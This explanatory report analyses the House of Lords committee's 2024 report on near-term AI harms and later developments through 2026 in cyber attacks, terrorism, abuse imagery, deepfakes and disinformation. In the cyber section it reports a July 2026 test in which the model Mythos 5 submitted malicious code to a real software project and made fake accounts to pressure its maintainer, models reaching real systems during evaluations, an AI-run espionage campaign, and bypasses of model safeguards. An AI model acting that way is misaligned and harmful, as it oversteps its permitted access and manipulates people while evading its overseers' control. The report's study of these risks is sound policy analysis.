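# The Stowell committee's 2024 report on near-term AI harms

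## What the committee said, and how it ranked the risks of AI

The House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee published *Large language models and generative AI* (2024) after an inquiry into how large language models (LLMs) would develop over the following three years. LLMs are AI systems trained on very large amounts of text to predict and produce language. The committee, whose members sit in the unelected upper chamber of the UK Parliament, was optimistic about the technology and compared its importance to that of the internet. It argued that ministers had become too absorbed in the most extreme dangers of AI and were moving too slowly on crimes that AI already made easier and on the economic gains that Britain stood to miss.

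The House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee, chaired by the Conservative peer Baroness Stowell of Beeston, normally covers the media, digital and creative industries. It opened the inquiry on 7 July 2023 and published its report on 2 February 2024, after questioning 41 expert witnesses and reviewing more than 900 pages of written evidence. Michael Wooldridge, a professor of computer science at Oxford, was the committee's specialist adviser. The report's three-year forecasts run to early 2027.

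### The policy it answered

In March 2023 the government published a White Paper, a formal statement of policy, which left AI regulation to existing regulators and promised them central support. Ministers also announced a taskforce on foundation models, the wider class of systems that includes LLMs. In April they gave the taskforce £100 million and asked it to develop British capability faster and encourage adoption.

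The committee traced how the government's emphasis changed over the following months. In June the Prime Minister announced a global summit on AI safety. On 7 July, the day the inquiry opened, the technology department said it had disbanded the AI Council, an expert body that had promoted the use of AI in business since 2019. In September the government renamed the taskforce the Frontier AI Taskforce, to mark its work on risks from the most advanced models, and dissolved the advisory board of the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation. At the summit, held at Bletchley Park in early November, ministers turned the taskforce into the AI Safety Institute (renamed the AI Security Institute in February 2025), a government body that tests advanced models. It had about £400 million to spend by the end of the decade. The department kept the taskforce's earlier duties, such as widening the use of AI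 in the public sector.

Witnesses disagreed about how to interpret this. Dame Wendy Hall, a computer scientist at Southampton, told the committee that the government had "pivoted" into a "tunnel of safety and security risks". Dame Angela McLean, the government's chief scientific adviser, thought the work was still balanced and only the rhetoric had changed. Ian Hogarth, who led the taskforce, defended dealing with national security first and thinking about opportunities later. The committee found some programmes that supported McLean's view, including a £400,000 competition on fairness in AI, though that was only about a thousandth of the sum promised to the Institute. It praised the summit but agreed with Hall.

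### The scale

The committee compared the risks of AI using the impact scale from the National Risk Register, the government's public list of national risks. It said its use of the scale was approximate.

| Level | Cost of the damage | People killed | Casualties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | Millions of pounds | 1 to 8 | 1 to 17 |
| Limited | Tens of millions of pounds | 9 to 40 | 18 to 80 |
| Moderate | Hundreds of millions of pounds | 41 to 200 | 81 to 400 |
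| Significant | Billions of pounds | 201 to 1,000 | 400 to 2,000 |
| Catastrophic | Tens of billions of pounds | Over 1,000 | Over 2,000 |

The committee rated near-term security risks, meaning malicious uses it expected within three years, between minor and moderate. On the scale, that range covers one to 200 deaths, or damage from millions of pounds to hundreds of millions. The committee was mainly thinking of cyber attacks, terrorism, synthetic child sexual abuse material (abuse images made or altered with AI) and disinformation.

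Catastrophic risks are in the bottom row. The committee described three plausible routes to them: a model that helps someone make and release a biological or chemical agent, cyber weapons that act and improve themselves with little human direction, and the sudden failure of a model on which water, power or military systems depend. It judged such events "not likely within three years" but would not rule them out, since nobody yet knew what the next generation of models could do. The report's threshold for a catastrophe varies slightly. In the chapter on risk, damage above £10 billion is enough by itself, while the formal conclusion refers to thousands of British deaths and tens of billions of pounds in damage. An attack that caused £12 billion in damage but no deaths would therefore meet the first threshold but probably not the second.

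Existential risk, a global threat to human life, falls outside the scale. In the committee's baseline scenario, people build extremely capable AI into important systems for political, economic or military advantage, then lose control of it, either by gradually handing over decisions or because the AI pursues goals that conflict with human welfare. The committee thought it "almost certain" that this would not happen within three years and "highly likely" that it would not happen within ten. In the executive summary, it more bluntly called the wider concerns "exaggerated".

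### The case for putting near-term risks first

The committee first argued that LLMs act as a force multiplier, meaning that they make existing malicious activity easier, cheaper or larger without creating a new kind of threat. A fraudster who already sends phishing emails, for example, can send more of them, in better English. The committee called its evidence for this "clear", and AI companies, regulators and security firms supported the claim. However, the claim is only about what LLMs do "in the first instance". It is also a weaker guide to the size of the harm than it seems, because a force multiplier can produce moderate or catastrophic harm, depending on the activity it helps. The committee's own example of a biological attack fits the definition too, since people have tried to make such weapons before and the worry is that a model would make it easier for those who lack the skill.

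The strongest part of the case is that the smaller harms had already begun. Offenders were using image generators to make abuse images during the committee's inquiry, and people could get round the safeguards on most models. Attackers also had the advantage of moving first, since governments and companies would need time to upgrade their defences. When the committee asked the government whether it was expanding those defences, it listed its programmes but declined to say.

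The committee relied on expert judgement for its claim that catastrophes were improbable within three years. Besides oral evidence, it cited submissions from the Royal Academy of Engineering, the technology department, Microsoft, Google and OpenAI. The last three build or sell the models in question, which is a reason for some care, but the committee also had specific grounds for the claim. Although researchers had shown that LLMs could already identify pathogens capable of causing a pandemic and suggest suppliers unlikely to raise an alarm, an attacker would still need expertise, materials and probably a sophisticated laboratory.

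The weakest premise is the last one, that attention to extreme risks draws effort away from ordinary ones. The committee attributed it to "several stakeholders", and its notes cite one witness and two companies, Kairoi and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. A firm that invests in AI has an interest in less talk of extinction, and the committee warned that some organisations might gain from playing risks up or down. Its history of the government's turn to safety does record losses, mostly in skills, industrial adoption and broad expert advice. It does not show that police or cyber defenders were short of resources because officials were worrying about superintelligence.

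### The blind spot

Summaries at the time tended to lead with the criticism of ministers. Antoniou's short legal notice, *The House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee publishes its report* (2024), put the "disproportionate emphasis on AI safety" near the top. This is accurate, but it makes it easy to miss that the committee did not dismiss catastrophic risk along with existential risk.

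McLean had told the committee that the government knew which warning signs to watch for in pandemics and similar emergencies, but that nobody had agreed on any for catastrophes caused by AI. OpenAI said in its written evidence that the science of measuring such risks was still "nascent". John McDermid, a professor of safety-critical systems at York, compared LLMs with civil aviation software, which engineers design so that they can find a fault quickly. He did not think anyone could yet analyse an LLM that way. The committee called this gap an "intelligence blind spot" and said in its summary that it "requires immediate attention", though in the chapter itself the committee asked only for "sober consideration". It wanted the AI Safety Institute to publish, as an immediate priority, an assessment of the engineering routes to catastrophe and the signs that a model was on one of them. It also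 asked for mandatory safety tests on the riskiest models.

The blind spot is a problem for the committee's own ranking. If nobody has agreed what signs would precede a catastrophe, the committee had no way to tell how wrong its judgement of "not likely within three years" might be, though that judgement may well have been right.

### Counting deaths

A catastrophe can be improbable and still matter as much as a more likely harm. A calculation with invented numbers illustrates why.

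Suppose that over three years there is a 90 per cent chance of a moderate event that kills 100 people and a 1 per cent chance of a catastrophic event that kills 20,000. The expected number of deaths is 90 (0.9 × 100) for the moderate event and 200 (0.01 × 20,000) for the catastrophe. The catastrophe's figure is more than twice as high, although it will almost certainly not happen. The two figures would be equal if the chance of catastrophe were 0.45 per cent.

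A catastrophe that only just qualified, with 1,001 deaths, would need a chance of about 9 per cent to match the moderate event. But the catastrophic level has no upper limit, and an engineered pandemic would kill far more than a thousand people, so a lower chance would be enough. The problem is greater for existential risk, because an outcome that is "highly likely" not to occur within ten years may still have a chance of several per cent, and that outcome is the death of everyone.

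The committee has a reasonable answer, though it did not spell it out. Moderate events can recur, and three of them in the example would bring expected deaths to 270 and reverse the result. A minister also cannot tell from expected deaths where the next pound will do most good. The government could immediately expand measures against fraud and abuse images, whereas against an engineered pandemic or a runaway cyber weapon the committee could mostly ask for research. Its recommendations follow that division. The ranking holds up fairly well as an order of work, but using it to show how much each danger matters would require probabilities that nobody had.

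Deaths and pounds are also poor units for measuring much of what the committee wanted the government to tackle faster. Its reasonable worst case (the most severe outcome that planners think plausible enough to prepare for) for abuse images was material so widespread that it overwhelmed the police. For disinformation, it was a national election whose result people disputed for years. Neither outcome fits easily into a table of casualties, and such a table would not count the harm to a child whose classmates share a fake nude image of her. Yet the committee gave all the near-term risks the same label, "minor to moderate".

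The committee classed bias and loss of privacy as societal risks and left them off the scale because their effects depend so much on context. But it pointed out that a biased medical system could kill people by misdiagnosing patients from minority groups, so the two lists can overlap. A reader who takes the table literally will underrate harms that the committee thought ministers were neglecting.

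### Long-term planning, then and now

The forecast about existential risk relied on what LLMs could not yet do. At an evidence session in the UK Parliament, Stowell asked whether LLMs presented "limited risk or existential risk". Phil Blunsom, chief scientist at the AI company Cohere, saw no strong existential risk from them. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley who has long warned about loss of control, gave a more qualified answer. He said LLMs were not on the direct path to superintelligence but were "a piece of the puzzle". They lacked, among other things, the ability to make and carry out long-term plans, which an AI would seem to need to overcome human resistance. He could not say with any certainty that researchers would take more than 20 years to develop what was missing.

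The committee also cited an early study of AI agents, by Megan Kinniment and colleagues, as evidence that no model could yet act and copy itself across the internet. Three years later, Kinniment is the first author of a widely followed measurement of agents' progress.

The measurement comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, and is expressed as a time horizon. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. Skilled people attempt a set of tasks, mostly in software, and METR records how long they take. It then runs a model on the same tasks and fits a curve showing how the model's chance of success falls as the human time grows. The 50 per cent time horizon is the human time at which the curve crosses one half. A two-hour horizon means that the model succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a person two hours, not that it can work unattended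 for two hours.

GPT-4, the leading model when Russell gave evidence, had a horizon of about four minutes. The best models reached about an hour by March 2025 and 14 and a half hours by February 2026. In May, METR warned that its existing tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. That November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that progress was still fast and had become harder to measure. The longer tasks bear directly on Russell's point. METR excludes work that splits easily into independent pieces, and its typical long task is more like debugging a complex system in which every repair exposes another fault. A model has to maintain a plan and revise it to complete such a task.

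The exact hours should be treated with some caution. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks of thirty minutes are hardly more difficult for the AI than tasks of two minutes. The early climb from GPT-4's level was therefore easier than the same multiple would be further up. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, tested the effect of uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time of the horizons changed by less than 10 per cent in every version of the analysis, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Neither finding brings the present figure close to four minutes.

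Progress is harder to chart on the things models still do badly. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two tests of judgement from the same update. METR asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff found none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Overcoming human resistance would presumably require this kind of judgement, against opponents who adapt, and performance on automatically marked software tasks is poor evidence of it. So models have gained only part of the ability Russell described as missing. With a couple of months left, the committee's three-year forecast about existential risk looks likely to hold, but its ten-year forecast has lost one of its better supporting arguments.

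### The objection in the Lords

Peers debated the report on 21 November 2024, by which time Labour was in government. The debate is recorded in the House of Lords' *Large Language Models and Generative AI (Communications and Digital Committee Report)* (2024). Lord Knight of Weymouth, a Labour peer who had joined the committee after it finished the report, agreed with most of it, including the complaint that ministers had taken too narrow a view of safety. He also agreed that a catastrophe was not imminent, but he did not think regulation should wait. He said that the risk still "needs a regulatory response", because AI could threaten humanity with extinction and systems more intelligent than people would be far more dangerous than present ones. Medicine and defence already have regulatory guard-rails.

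Lord Strasburger, a Liberal Democrat, was less friendly. He counted seven paragraphs on existential risk out of 259 and objected to the committee's "hope" that concern about it would decline. He said a forecast limited to three years was not very reassuring to anyone who planned to live longer. He borrowed a comparison from the astronomer Lord Rees and likened precautions to fire insurance, which people buy without expecting their house to burn down. This is the expected-deaths argument, with the addition that nobody gets a second chance after an extinction. Lord Griffiths of Burry Port, who had sat on the committee throughout, told the House that he had dissented at the start, when Wooldridge urged members to keep their focus on the positive.

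Stowell opened the House of Lords debate by asking for better early warning of biological attacks, destructive cyber weapons and infrastructure failure, which she thought more pressing as AI systems became more able to direct themselves. In the same speech she said that the "greatest danger" was failing to seize the opportunities. She cited the risk of falling behind competitors and an estimate that French public spending on AI was 60 per cent higher than Britain's. Falling behind would be serious, but a country can recover from a slow start in an industry, and she did not compare this danger with the catastrophes she had listed.

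Stowell gave a better reason for scepticism in her closing speech. She said that during the inquiry the committee had come to see the argument over existential threat as partly a power struggle within the technology industry, and that it did not want to be drawn into policies that would concentrate power in a few companies. That is a good reason to ask who gains from a warning, but it cannot show that the warning is false, and companies that would rather avoid safety rules also have a motive to dismiss it.

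Lord Vallance, the science minister, replied that experts were divided and that a central government team was monitoring AI risks. He said that in the long term the team's work must include assessing whether and when "autonomous harm" would emerge. Lord Fairfax returned to the subject on 8 January 2026 in a House of Lords debate on superintelligence, which he had initiated, and told peers that the country might have only about five years to protect itself.

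## Cyber attacks and terrorism

The House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee listed cyber attacks first among its near-term security risks. It expected hostile states, organised criminals and people with little technical skill to take an interest in LLMs. Most of the uses it described were familiar frauds. A phishing email tricks someone into opening a harmful link or giving away a password, and a fraudulent website imitates a bank or an employer for the same purpose. LLMs make both easier to produce in bulk. The committee had also seen reports of LLMs built to write code for attacks.

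Voice cloning uses AI to copy a real person's voice. In September 2023, Phil Blunsom of Cohere told the Communications and Digital Committee that he doubted the public knew how perfect the copies had become (transcript, *Large language models*, 2023). He pointed to banks that accept a customer's voice as proof of identity. The committee later singled out systems vulnerable to voice cloning when it asked ministers to expand existing defences.

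The list also covered attacks on the models themselves. An attacker can write input that makes a model ignore its safety rules or reveal confidential information, or can corrupt the data it learns from. A company that uses an LLM for customer service therefore has one more piece of software to defend. These attacks don't fit the force-multiplier idea well, because they weren't possible before LLMs existed.

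### Small gains and large bills

The committee's main witness on the size of the danger was Chris Anley, chief scientist at the British security company NCC Group. He said the firm saw "little to no direct evidence" of AI in the attacks it helped clients respond to. It had found anecdotal signs of fake emails, fake websites and cloned voices while monitoring wider criminal activity. In NCC Group's own research, LLMs made an attacker slightly more efficient and slightly more capable. Anley put the overall increase in risk at "small to moderate". He thought it worth watching because the risk from ransomware, in which criminals lock an organisation's files and demand payment, had already grown enormously.

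The committee summarised this as "efficiency and lower barriers to entry, rather than game-changing capability leaps". The summary is fair but omits how little use of AI Anley had seen in real attacks. NCC Group (2024) welcomed the report and called the gains its scientist had reported "moderate" but "noteworthy", which is slightly stronger than what he told the committee.

The committee cited WannaCry to show that moderate gains could still be expensive. This 2017 attack affected 30 per cent of NHS trusts, the bodies that run hospitals and other health services in England, and cost £92 million. On the committee's scale, an event that costs tens of millions of pounds is "limited", the second of five levels, and WannaCry was close to the top of that level. If the cost had risen in proportion to the number of trusts affected, an attack on a third of them would have cost about £102 million and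 counted as "moderate".

The committee's reasonable worst case was an attack with higher infection rates in critical public services or national infrastructure. By the same arithmetic, an attack on every NHS trust would have cost roughly £307 million, which is still moderate. The real figure would probably be higher, because a hospital that loses its systems can send patients to a neighbour only if the neighbour's systems work. Even so, the example supports the committee's rating for a single attack on a single service.

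The rating works less well for the combined harm from many attacks. Constantin (2026), in *NCSC annual review*, cites government research estimating that malicious cyber activity costs British organisations £14.7 billion a year. If AI raised that cost by 10 per cent, the extra damage would be nearly £1.5 billion a year, which would rate as "significant" on the scale if it came from one event. This could happen without any single attack being worse than WannaCry. The carmaker Jaguar Land Rover did suffer a worse attack in 2025, reporting direct costs of about £196 million, but nobody has attributed that attack to AI.

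### Familiar weaknesses

The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the intelligence agency GCHQ, advises British organisations on cyber threats and helps them respond to serious attacks. Its view of AI is close to the committee's. In *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), a chapter of the annual review it published on 3 November, the NCSC judged AI highly likely to make hostile actors faster and more efficient but unlikely to change their goals fundamentally. It considered it "almost certain" that AI would act as a force multiplier, a phrase the committee had also used. According to Constantin, the NCSC received 1,831 reports of attacks in the year to August 2026, gave support in 337 cases and rated 80 as nationally significant. Most successful attackers used known flaws, stolen passwords or deception.

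Richard Horne, who runs the NCSC, warned of an unprecedented rise in incidents within months. He worried that attackers could now find long-neglected flaws on an enormous scale. Martin (2026), in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, quotes him as saying that the rise was "not because AI has invented new ways to attack us".

The expected rise in attacks did not appear for most of 2026. Software makers issued patches at record rates over the summer, but Martin (2026), in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, reported in September that nobody had yet seen a comparable increase in attacks. On 24 November, Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*, reported that the NCSC had observed more AI-assisted attacks since September, across several sectors. The attackers were combining cheap AI models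 with software designed for authorised security testing, and one such package was reportedly behind a breach at the European Commission. The NCSC said that none of the weaknesses the attackers exploited was new.

This closely matches what the committee predicted, including its concern about openly available models. Anthropic's records also support the prediction. Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026) summarises the company's study of 832 accounts that it banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. About two-thirds had used AI to write malware or similar tools. The study covers only people whom one company caught, so it is better evidence of what attackers want from AI than of how much damage they do with it. But it also found that attacks were becoming more autonomous, which the committee had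 treated as a different kind of danger.

### The line at autonomous tools

The committee distinguished ordinary cybercrime from the sophisticated, autonomous and self-improving cyber weapons that it listed among the possible causes of catastrophe. It thought such weapons did not yet exist, though developers were making progress on the components. Its notes cited a government assessment that generative AI was unlikely to fully automate hacking by 2025.

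Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) came close to contradicting that assessment. The company reported that a group it believed to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used its Claude model against about 30 organisations and broken into a few of them. By Anthropic's estimate, the model did 80 to 90 per cent of the work and people intervened at a handful of important decisions. The model also made mistakes, such as claiming to have found login details that did not work. The case fits "easier, not new" in its aims and methods, since espionage is an old crime and the group relied mostly on ordinary tools. The division of labour was new, however, because the group used AI to replace most of the skilled people such a campaign would normally need.

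Official test results have since diverged further from the committee's assessment. The AI Security Institute tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 before their release in 2026. Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) records Lords questions on 16 June, when the minister said the risks, particularly from Mythos, had led the government to issue advice to companies. She added that basic precautions would generally blunt many of the new capabilities.

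On 1 December the NCSC announced that two AI models had solved the hardest of the Institute's cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for practising attacks, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change*. The designers had planted no flaw for the models to find. The NCSC described this as "a significant step up in cyber capability" and titled its own post *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*. Success in a simulation does not prove that a model could defeat alert defenders on a live network. Still, only a month earlier the agency had expected AI to enhance existing techniques more than to find new vulnerabilities, as ABC News' *UK cyber chief says UK will face AI cyberattacks on critical infrastructure* (2026) reported.

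The two critical flaws that researchers using AI found in PHP in October 2026 also count against that expectation. PHP is a programming language behind about 70 per cent of websites, and the flaws could let an intruder take control of a web server. Governments and companies hurried to install the fixes. SC Media UK, in *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* (2026), reported that by 26 October attackers had broken into a researcher's decoy servers, but there were no reports of mass exploitation. Although the flaws were newly discovered, breaking into websites through faulty software is an old practice. The discoveries also show that defenders can benefit from using AI to find flaws, provided they find them before attackers do and everyone installs the fixes quickly.

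The claim "easier, not new" is therefore hard to refute, because almost any attack looks old if described broadly enough. The clearest exceptions involved no criminal. Over the summer of 2026, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real-world systems during security evaluations, mostly by basic means. The AI Security Institute's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) describes a July test in which Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The Institute said that no harm resulted, and the model was running without its cyber safeguards. But the model was not acting as a force multiplier, because there was no malicious person whose efforts it could multiply.

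The committee was right that highly capable autonomous tools did not exist in early 2024, but it wrongly expected autonomy, great skill and self-improvement to arrive together, with catastrophic results. Autonomy came first, combined with ordinary methods, and the damage so far has been far less than catastrophic. None of these cases involved a weapon that improved itself as it spread.

The NCSC thinks it "highly likely" that criminals will use AI-powered malware in a ransomware attack on critical national infrastructure by 2028, about a year after the committee's forecast period ends. Computer Weekly's *Hostile states launched 200 attacks on UK infrastructure in five months* reports the NCSC's count for January to May 2026. An attack on Poland's energy grid in December 2025, which Britain and the EU blamed on Russia's security service, could have cut off power to 500,000 people if it had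 succeeded.

### Codes, laws and defences

The committee wanted ministers to work with industry "at pace" to expand existing defences. The government's first substantial measure was a code of practice on the cyber security of AI, published at the end of January 2025 after a consultation that drew 123 responses. UK Parliament's *The Government response to the Call for Views on the cyber security* (2025) records that the code is voluntary, comes with a guide for smaller firms and will inform a global standard. The NCSC said the European Telecommunications Standards Institute would develop that standard.

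The code helps organisations protect AI systems, so it addresses the committee's concern about attacks on models. It does little to stop a criminal from using an LLM to attack a company with outdated software. The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill is more relevant there, because it would place legal duties on organisations whose failure could affect many others. It would regulate data centres, managed service providers that run other organisations' computer systems, and companies that control large electrical loads. The Bill was at its remaining stages in the Commons on 16 June 2026, more than two years after the committee's report, and still had to go through the Lords.

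In November 2026 the NCSC announced money for the kind of expansion the committee wanted, including £70 million for a centre that will use AI to look for vulnerabilities across infrastructure and the wider economy. Another £60 million will pay for the first phase of Cyber Shield, a national network of AI agents that detect and block attacks. A pilot on government networks had already found hundreds of potential security problems, some of them critical. Ministers also plan to consult on making technology companies liable for breaches caused by insecure products.

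Officials disagree somewhat about how much this can achieve. The NCSC says in its annual review that the "structural advantage will remain with defenders" because they own their systems and can change them, but only if they invest. Dave Chismon, one of the agency's technology chiefs, warned in September that defenders could not yet use AI as freely as attackers and that attacks would probably grow in the meantime.

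### Terrorism

The committee had less evidence on terrorism. It cited a 2023 report by Europol, the EU's police agency, which found LLMs useful for terrorism and propaganda. Terrorists might use them to write and translate propaganda or to obtain instructions for attacks, and might adapt openly available models to make them better at either task. The committee gave the example of LLaMA, a Meta model that leaked onto the forum 4chan. Users there reportedly turned it into hate-speech chatbots within two weeks and evaded efforts to take them down.

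As a baseline, the committee noted that terrorists killed 93 people in England and Wales between April 2003 and March 2021. That is about five a year, which would count as minor on the scale. The average is misleading because the London bombings of July 2005 killed 52 of the 93 and would count as moderate alone. In the committee's reasonable worst case, attacks would rise directly because of propaganda written by LLMs or weapons built with their instructions. Such a rise would be hard to detect from the death toll, since an increase of a quarter would add little more than one death a year to a figure that already varies far more. Investigators would need evidence from individual cases, such as an attacker's conversations with a chatbot.

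In January 2024 the government told the committee that it was monitoring early-stage experimentation with generative AI for terrorist purposes. In the Lords exchange in June 2026, a peer said that the AI Security Institute had found ways round the safeguards on Mythos and Fable before their launch, including some that could yield instructions for making dangerous substances. The minister confirmed that the Institute had tested the models but did not address this claim. If the peer was right, the committee's warning about weak safeguards still applied to some of the most advanced models two years later.

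## Child abuse images, deepfakes and disinformation

The committee had mostly described what terrorists might do with AI, but offenders were already using it to make child sexual abuse material (CSAM). In October 2023 the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity that finds abuse images online and gets them taken down, warned that offenders could download legal software and use it offline to make illegal images "with no opportunity for detection".

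A company that runs an image generator on its own servers can refuse a request, record it or report the user, but nobody can do this when an offender runs a copy of the model on a home computer. The House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee therefore expected more abuse images in circulation and more chances for offenders to groom and coerce vulnerable people. It also thought the police might find it harder to identify and help real victims. Investigators study such images partly to identify the child, so a realistic synthetic image can lead them to search for a child who does not exist.

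Many synthetic images involve real children. A government factsheet, *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026), says that offenders often use the likeness of a child they know or of an existing victim, and that they use the images for grooming and blackmail. The IWF found one anonymous webpage with links to AI models that reproduced the likenesses of 128 named victims.

### What the counts can show

The committee's baseline was 255,000 webpages of abuse material in a year, potentially containing millions of images. AI accounted for a small proportion of this material. In 2025 the IWF confirmed 311,610 reports as abuse material or links to it, 7 per cent more than in 2024. If a report is roughly equivalent to a webpage, the total had risen by about 22 per cent since the committee's figure.

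The number of AI-generated abuse videos grew much faster. The IWF identified 3,443 in 2025, an increase of 26,385 per cent. The count is more informative than the percentage, which implies only 13 videos in 2024 and so mainly shows that the technology had just become usable. About two-thirds of the videos fell into the most severe legal category, a higher share than for material made without AI.

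A count from earlier in the year looks inconsistent with this one, probably because it counted reports, each of which can cover many files. DIGIT, a technology news site, reported that the IWF had removed 426 pieces of AI abuse material between January and October 2025, twice as many as a year before, but the government's announcement of the same data refers to reports. Depictions of children under three had risen from 5 to 92. At that rate the IWF would have handled about 510 AI reports over the whole year, still fewer than two in every thousand of its total.

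These figures cover only what the IWF found online. They exclude images that offenders make offline and never share, which is the use the charity had warned about.

The counts also can't show whether the committee's worst case, in which abuse material overwhelms the police, has happened. That would require figures on backlogs and on how many victims officers identify. But the factsheet cites an official estimate that up to 840,000 people in the UK have a sexual interest in children, of whom the authorities have identified a minority. The police were far from dealing with every potential offender before AI added to their work, which makes the worst case more plausible than it sounds.

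### A law against the models

Making, possessing or sharing an AI-generated child abuse image was already illegal, because the Protection of Children Act 1978 covers "pseudo-photographs", meaning images that look like photographs, however they were made. But it was legal to possess the model that produced the image. Offenders had been training ordinary image models further on abuse images or on pictures of a particular child, and selling the resulting models.

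The Crime and Policing Act 2026 makes it an offence to make, adapt, possess, supply or offer to supply a tool for creating CSAM, with a maximum sentence of five years in prison. The tool can be a program, a file or an online service. People have a defence if they received the tool without asking for it and did not keep it for an unreasonable time, or if they had no reason to suspect what it was. Crime investigators, the intelligence agencies and Ofcom, the communications regulator, have further defences.

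The new offence covers only part of the IWF's offline scenario. The government says it will not criminalise AI developers, since it targets people who optimise models for abuse. Someone who downloads a general image model and misuses it without altering it would still be breaking the older law on images, but probably not the new one. The offence also doesn't make offline use easier to detect. It would help most when police seize a computer and find an adapted model but no images.

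The Bill received Royal Assent on 29 April 2026, but under the Act's commencement section the offence takes effect in England and Wales only when a minister makes regulations. The authorities in Scotland and Northern Ireland set their own dates. The official text still marked the offence as not in force in late August 2026, two and a half years after the committee had asked ministers to move "at pace". Many of the Act's other offences were also not yet in force, according to Datalaw's *Crime and Policing Act 2026 New Offences*, which describes a training session for lawyers.

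The Act also addresses a legal barrier to testing models. Checking whether a model will produce abuse images means trying to make it do so, and success would be a crime. *Letter from Lord Hanson to Lord Davies detailing government amendments* (Hanson, 2025) explained that without such tests, developers cannot tell when their safeguards fail or whether a repair has worked. The amendments allowed ministers to create a defence for authorised testers. It can extend to extreme pornography, intimate images made without consent and other kinds of abuse material, such as advice on grooming.

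Ministers can authorise AI companies and charities such as the IWF to test AI systems, according to the government's announcement, *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source*. Liz Kendall, the technology secretary, said the tests would ensure that developers could make AI systems "safe at the source". Some campaigners wanted the government to go further, the BBC reported in *UK seeking to curb AI child sex abuse imagery with tougher testing*. Permission to test is useful, but a developer who doesn't want to know the results can choose not to test.

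### Searching for known images

One power that took effect immediately lets border officers scan a traveller's phone or laptop when they reasonably suspect it holds abuse images. The scan takes about 15 seconds and compares files with a police database of known material. In trials, officers examined 44 devices with their owners' consent, and 70 per cent produced useful intelligence.

Online platforms use a similar technique called hash matching, in which software compares each file's digital fingerprint with those of known illegal files. On 16 November 2026 the government announced new Ofcom codes that extend hash matching to pornography sites (DCMS, *Crackdown on child sexual abuse material as new laws force porn sites*, 2026).

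Both methods work well against old images that offenders keep sharing. Newly generated images are harder to catch because they are in no database until somebody finds and adds them, and an offender with an image generator can keep producing more. The IWF welcomed a further requirement in the codes for services to take steps against unknown abuse material. That requirement will matter more as generators improve, but it is harder to meet because software has to classify what an image shows.

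### Sexual deepfakes of adults

The committee treated deepfakes mainly as a tool of disinformation. It said AI models could create fake video and audio that even experts found increasingly hard to identify, and it quoted the NCSC, which expected more advanced deepfake campaigns before the next national vote. It discussed voice cloning separately, as a way to get past security checks.

The committee's lists of near-term security and societal risks don't mention sexual deepfakes of adults. Its paragraph on CSAM came closest, quoting a Stanford Internet Observatory forecast that realistic "adult images" would soon be much easier to generate. The inquiry's focus on language models can't explain the omission, since the committee discussed image generators when the victims were children. In the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee's *Corrected oral evidence* (2023), one of its witnesses,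 Stuart Russell, had already recommended a ban on "deep fakes of certain types", though he did not say which types.

The gap became obvious in January 2026, when users of the social network X were asking Grok, its built-in chatbot, to alter photographs of real women so that they appeared undressed or in very little clothing, and Grok was posting the results publicly. There were also reports of sexualised images of children. On 12 January Ofcom opened a formal investigation into X under the Online Safety Act, which requires platforms to protect users from illegal content. Kendall promised to bring into force an offence that Parliament had passed the year before.

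A justice minister signed the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 (Commencement No. 5) Regulations 2026* (2026) three days later. From 6 February it was a crime to create, or to ask someone else to create, a fake intimate image of an adult without that person's consent. The speed suggests that the earlier delay had more to do with priorities than with legal difficulty.

The Crime and Policing Act then made it an offence to make, adapt, possess or supply software for generating intimate images of people, according to Osborne Clarke's *Online Safety*. This includes "nudification" apps, which turn an ordinary photograph into a fake nude. The Act also requires platforms to remove intimate images within 48 hours of a valid report, according to UKTN's *New law cracks down on misogynistic abuse online* (2026).

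The law was less clear on chatbots. Hansard records a minister telling the Lords in November 2025 that the Online Safety Act applied to chatbots that let users share content with one another or that search live websites. This covered Grok's public posts on X, but might not cover a chatbot that makes an image for one user in private without searching the web. By early 2026 ministers were worried about such gaps, and Wiggin's *Intimate Image Abuse and AI Chatbots* discusses how the new Act tries to close them. Osborne Clarke notes that the government could now extend existing online safety duties to providers of AI services.

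The Grok case fits the committee's general theory better than most of its own examples. Before AI, making fake nudes took time and image-editing skill. Grok's users already had an audience and needed only a photograph and a one-sentence prompt.

### A $10 million campaign for $1,000

The committee relied heavily on Lyric Jain for its evidence on disinformation. Jain founded Logically, a company that sells services to counter disinformation. The committee reported his view that the campaign Russia's Internet Research Agency directed at the 2016 US presidential election had cost at least $10 million, and that a private individual could now generate comparable material with AI for $1,000.

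On those figures, AI had cut the cost by a factor of 10,000. Jain had given the committee a range of $10 million to $20 million, so the factor could be as high as 20,000. He had also made a broader claim, which he attributed to experts, that someone could replicate such campaigns for about $1,000. The committee rightly applied the $1,000 figure only to the materials, because another of Jain's figures contradicts the broader claim.

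He said that 60 to 80 per cent of the Russian money had gone on creating early content and testing which messages worked on which audiences. If AI made all of that free, a $10 million campaign would still cost between $2 million and $4 million, at least 2,000 times Jain's $1,000.

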